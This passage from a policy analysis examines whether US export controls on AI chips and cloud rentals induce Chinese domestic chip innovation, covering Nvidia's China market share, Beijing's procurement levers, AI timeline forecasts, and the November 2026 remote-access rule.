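| Period | Nvidia's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | About 95% | Huang's statement |
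| 2025 | 55% | Hutong Research's estimate for the year |
| December 2025 | About zero | Sales of data-centre chips at that moment |
| January–June 2026 | 34% | Chips shipped, as counted by IDC |

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) put Chinese chipmakers' share of AI chips above half. That fits IDC's count, in which Huawei and the next four Chinese suppliers together had 47% and six smaller Chinese suppliers had some of the rest.

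Nvidia's products are harder to identify. Kessler called H200 shipments trivial in mid-July, so almost none of the 678,000 chips can have been licensed H200s. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. Some were probably weaker cards that needed no special licence, and others may have reached China unofficially.

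Counting chips also gives a cheap graphics card the same weight as a powerful training processor. Nvidia's share of China's new computing power could be well above or below 34%, depending on the mix of chips. IDC counted roughly 2 million AI chips of all brands in six months, so Nvidia's share of units could rise sharply if IDC includes the 3 million RTX Pro cards.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk argued in August 2025 that Nvidia's Chinese rivals could gain market share without selling many more chips, because the market had shrunk since Nvidia had 95% of it. But IDC's figures for 2026 show real growth, with nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it follows shipping more chips than a year earlier.

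### How Beijing can undo the policy

In the earlier invented example, the Chinese firm needs about 27% of the market to cover its research cost of $0.4 billion a year. Suppose that its fabs can fill any order and that sales of older American chips cut its possible share from 60% to 20%.

| Case | Firm's possible share | Expected profit before research cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full American ban | 60% | $0.9 billion | Invests |
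| Older American chips on sale | 20% | $0.3 billion | Stays out |
| Older chips on sale, plus Chinese state purchasing | 30% | $0.45 billion | Invests |

Washington's policy works in the second row. But if the Chinese government tells state companies to buy domestic chips, and their orders are worth another 10% of the market, or even 7%, the firm goes ahead. The state doesn't have to subsidize the firm, because the buyers get chips for their money. Beijing loses the difference in value between those chips and the better American ones its companies could have bought.

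Washington could respond by allowing better chips, which might take another 10% of the market from the Chinese firm. Beijing could then increase its purchases again. Each step by Washington would give China more computing power, which the control is meant to prevent. Beijing can also block the American chips at any point, which would return the firm to the situation in the first row of the table.

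Beijing already steers companies toward Chinese chips. Rhodium Group lists rules on cybersecurity, energy efficiency and "autonomous and controllable" technology that officials can use to exclude foreign products. They can also leave a rule unenforced until a Chinese substitute is ready, as they did when companies bought H20s despite the energy guidelines. In December 2025 they were considering a quota that would let a company buy more H200s if it bought more Chinese chips. Geopolitechs reported that officials would probably deliver the decision privately, through "window guidance".

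Under a quota of this kind, American sales could help Huawei. A cloud company that badly wanted H200s for training would order more Ascend chips to get them, and Huawei would gain customers that had preferred Nvidia.

Hashimzade and Sun's model suggests why Beijing might not want to keep out all foreign chips. In the model, the importing government normally taxes the foreign product to help its own firm. But when the network effect is strong and the products are weak substitutes, it does better to lower the tax, and may even subsidise imports, because the benefit to its users from having more of both products outweighs the cost to its budget. Letting in some H200s for training while reserving inference for Chinese chips is roughly what such a government would do. The model leaves out national security, which gives Beijing a further reason to limit imports.

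In the model, research subsidies in one country encourage subsidies in the other. Washington could therefore allow sales of older chips to China, and Beijing might still spend more on Huawei's research, particularly if Nvidia used its Chinese revenue to develop better products.

### The debate inside China

Many of the Chinese writers who opposed buying the H200 agreed with Lutnick that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Hu Xijin, a prominent commentator, called them an open American strategy to keep Chinese companies dependent and reduce their urgency to develop their own chips. He would accept limited purchases only if they helped China's technology advance. The state newspaper Economic Daily wrote that Chinese chips were already on official procurement lists, and other official commentary warned that Nvidia's CUDA software would lock customers in.

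Rhodium Group says that American officials' talk of getting China "addicted" gave Beijing's security hardliners more reason to demand self-reliance. A policy that depends on the other government allowing purchases works less well if officials announce that the purchases will weaken the buying country's industry.

Critics also distrusted American supply. Economic Daily argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore confidence after Washington's reversals. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang said the United States could approve sales one day and ban them the next, and accused Nvidia of trying to clear unwanted stock. He also claimed that China had suffered no shortage after it stopped buying the H20 and that some Chinese computing centres were underused.

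Companies that needed to train models disagreed. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told Caixin that domestic chips only matched the H20 and that the H200 was the best commercial option, even at a higher price. An analyst at a chip-design firm said that many companies already had code written for Nvidia's Hopper generation, so they could use the H200 almost immediately.

The cloud representative didn't fear lock-in, because China had once imported all its computers and later learned to make them. He expected companies to buy both imported and domestic chips and catch up gradually. If he is right, access to the H200 would help Chinese AI companies now without making them permanently dependent on Nvidia.

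Some companies want to buy American chips and also make their own. Alibaba sought Nvidia's H200s and received American approval to buy them. While the licences were delayed, it introduced the Zhenwu 810E, an AI chip for training and inference. Its chip unit, T-Head, supplied 7% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's cloud business benefits from easy access to Nvidia's chips, but T-Head has more to gain when they are scarce.

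## When is faster domestic innovation a price worth paying?

Narrow controls, promises of future supply and sales of older chips all limit induced innovation by letting Chinese companies use foreign products. They also give those companies computing power that Washington might have denied them. How much of that computing power is worth allowing depends mainly on how soon advanced AI will matter for national security and how fast Chinese production can grow.

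### Short and long timelines

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), traces much of the argument over chip controls to a disagreement about how soon major AI advances will come. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and give whichever country has it a large military advantage. If so, holding China back now matters much more than avoiding a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, warns that the controls create competitors in an industry the United States dominates. If the important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then.

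Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis accepts both arguments and expects the controls to help China in the long run unless AI does something important in the short run. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes AI company CEOs' forecasts seriously but adds a few years to account for their incentives, which puts the date around 2030.

Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking machines, much as Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020. This would probably induce less research than restricting both. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast would still reject the proposal, because it would let China buy the best chips during the years when he expects them to matter most.

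Patel also argues that a trained model achieves little until people use it widely, which takes many chips. A country could therefore copy the best American model and still lack the chips to make much use of it.

### The break-even date

An invented example shows how the two forecasts combine. Suppose a control deprives China of computing power equal to 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit. The research it induces adds nothing to China's computing power for three years, then adds a fixed amount every year. The table shows the control's net effect on China's computing power, in millions of H100s.

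| Added each year after year 3 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 | Year 23 |
| 0.5 million | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | Year 7 |
| 1 million | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +5.0 | Year 5 |

The control works in every row if advanced AI matters most in year 3, but only in the first row if it matters most in year 10. In that row, Chinese firms have customers and money but lack something they can't buy, such as lithography machines.

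The example holds the denied computing power fixed at 2 million H100s. If Chinese companies would otherwise have obtained another 500,000 every year, the extra production in the middle row would never make up the loss.

### How fast can Chinese output grow?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expects faster growth, with SMIC's capacity for advanced chips rising from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies for them a year.

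These estimates conflict less than they seem to. SMIC makes phone chips as well as AI chips, and AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. The research group Epoch AI considers the shortage of that memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese output, according to the Russian trade report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026). Huawei's share can also fall while its output grows quickly, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

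Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's matters most if Washington wants to stay ahead of China. If Washington wants to keep China from running a particular military system, Huawei's total output matters more, and 2% of Nvidia's output may be plenty to run that system.

Huawei may be improving its chip designs faster than it is increasing its output. In September 2026 it said its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI models, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

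### Computing power for rent

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in data centres abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Some of the deals were large. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s.

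Renting chips to Chinese companies had some advantages in limiting induced innovation. It served demand that might otherwise have gone to Huawei, and it kept Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies also couldn't stockpile rented chips, because they lost access when the service ended. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese AI through American cloud providers.

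However, a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, and Chinese companies could rent Blackwells they weren't allowed to buy. Rentals also probably took few sales from Huawei in 2026, since Chinese fabs couldn't meet demand. Rentals would have done more to limit Huawei's research later, once it had chips to spare.

Tan describes cutting off rentals as leverage that Washington can use only once. The threat is useful in negotiations while Chinese companies depend on the service, but carrying it out gives them a reason not to depend on it again.

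### The November 2026 rule

Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send these chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

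Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Blackwell chip has roughly twice the computing power of an H100, so INF Tech's arrangement was about six times the threshold.

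Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to recommend products and posts, because BIS does not consider that use the same threat.

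The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Another part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The rental limits give Chinese designers more customers, but the limits on foreign manufacturing make them more dependent on SMIC, which has almost no spare capacity.

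Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use the chips in them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. BIS has little power to stop this, because a sale inside the country is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would give it that power.

If Chinese companies moved their rentals to the United States, Huawei would gain no customers and the US government could still cut off the service later. Tan thinks these companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

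### How much computing power is at stake?

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres provided roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms before the rule (reported by Kok and colleagues). Figures from the Institute for Progress suggest a share of about 22%, or 1 million H100 equivalents out of 4.6 million.

King (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100s of US compute through the cloud, and considers the low end more likely. The top of the range is King's estimate of all the chips available for commercial rent worldwide. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies.

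Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the rented total to reach 2.8 million H100s and China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of China's total on American-designed chips. The table shows what would happen if rentals stopped growing or disappeared and nothing replaced them.

| Rentals at the end of 2027 | China's total | Change from the projection |
|---|---|---|
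| 2.8 million, as projected | 8.8 million | None |
| 1 million, as in 2026 | 7.0 million | −20% |
| None | 6.0 million | −32% |

Even without rentals, China would have more computing power than in 2026. Chinese-designed chips account for about 3.1 million of the projected total, so their number would have to almost double to replace the rented ones.

Smugglers may fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips make the control less effective, but they can also take sales from Huawei.

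### The first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that losing access to computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan AI model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-east Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Some of these deals might have qualified for licences, so sellers may again be restricting trade more than the control requires, as they did after the 2007 military rule.

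China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has strong ones available. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, and it restricted rare-earth exports after Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in 2025.

So far, Chinese companies have mostly reported having less computing power, as one would expect when domestic chipmakers are already sold out. But Kok and colleagues say the rule is likely to turn domestic chips from a backup plan into a priority. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects large companies that invested early in their own data centres and hardware, such as Alibaba and Baidu, to cope best. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI would have to rent computing power from these rivals, and some of their payments could fund Alibaba's own chip designs.

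Beijing was already planning to favour domestic suppliers before the November rule. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Beijing was drafting a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres using 80% Chinese technology. The rule can't have induced research that orders for these data centres would have funded anyway, though earlier controls may have helped to inspire the plan.

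### Doing more with fewer chips

Controls can also induce innovation that needs no new chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an AI model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and said training cost about $5–6 million, a figure that leaves out research and staff costs.

DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had modified for China to meet the American limits. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication with other chips, ICLE reports. To do this, they wrote code at a lower level than Nvidia's CUDA software.

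Getting more work from each chip becomes more valuable as chips become scarcer. If China lost all its projected rentals in 2027, its developers would need to get about 47% more work from each remaining chip to make up for the loss. They could start on this immediately, whereas designing a new chip takes years.

In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan named limited access to computing power as one reason that Chinese firms focus on efficient models. Another is Beijing's policy priorities, so some of this work would have happened without the controls. Finding ways to save chips also keeps a company's best engineers from working on other problems.

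No design choice available to Washington removes the incentive to write more efficient code, because that incentive comes from the shortage of computing power that the control is meant to cause. Restricting machines or parts won't stop programmers from acting on it. But officials can influence which resources engineers try to save by choosing what to restrict. The 2022 limits, for example, covered the speed of connections between chips as well as their computing performance, and DeepSeek's method made better use of slow connections.

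Chinese efficiency gains don't always narrow the American lead. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American developers can use them on far more chips. But the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about 6.5 months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. A key reason, according to the Institute for Progress, is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, but limits on access to the stronger models might.

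A gap of 6.5 months is a small gain in exchange for faster Chinese innovation if the aim is to keep China from having good models. The case for denying China chips is stronger if the aim is to limit how widely it can use those models, since better models still need chips to run.

### Research at American firms

If ITIF is right that sales to China fund American research, controls that block those sales also reduce that research. For example, if a firm always spends a fifth of its revenue on research, losing $10 billion in sales cuts its research by $2 billion. Like induced innovation in China, this reduces the American lead in later years.

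Defenders of the controls reply that customers elsewhere will buy what Chinese companies can't. This has largely been true for AI chips. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026, according to Asia Times. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the last quarter before it stopped them. A full year of sales at that rate would equal less than 5% of the $215.9 billion.

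But some of Nvidia's customers elsewhere were serving Chinese companies. Megaspeed International, for instance, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in South-east Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The November rule puts this business at risk too. Tan warns that the burden of checking customers could also lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers have few to export.

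There is less evidence that American toolmakers can replace their Chinese customers. In 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that demand from other countries made up for lost Chinese sales within a few quarters, and that the previous 24 months had been among the best ever for American toolmakers. But Chinese fabs were stockpiling American machines at the time, so those results don't show how well toolmakers would do without Chinese customers. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied had trouble replacing customers on the Entity List. A control that stopped most Chinese purchases could therefore reduce toolmakers' research more than existing controls have.

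Controls can also protect American firms from competition. Allen notes that parts of the December 2024 package help Nvidia by hurting its Chinese rivals.

### When to accept more induced innovation

A policymaker who expects advanced AI to transform military power before about 2030 should usually accept more induced innovation if Chinese firms can't turn it into many chips by then. The November rule probably meets that condition because SMIC has little spare capacity and memory is scarce. Beijing was also already planning to support domestic chips. The case would be weaker if smugglers or American data centres replaced most of the rented computing power.

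Even on that forecast, a control isn't worth much for products that Chinese firms can nearly supply themselves, such as etching and deposition tools.

A policymaker who expects the important advances to take ten years or more should usually accept more induced innovation only if the control will hold back Chinese production for most of that time. Controls on EUV lithography may qualify. On this forecast, it would have been better to keep renting chips to Chinese companies and save the threat of a cut-off for later.

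This policymaker should also consider Taiwan. ICLE warns that if China could make its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose from a war that destroyed TSMC's fabs, while the United States would still depend on them.

The tradeoff in banning chip rentals will change as Chinese production grows. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a ban on renting foreign chips will bring it customers it can serve, and will induce more research than it does today. Washington could then lift the ban, but companies that lost their rented chips in 2026 might not want to depend on foreign chips again.
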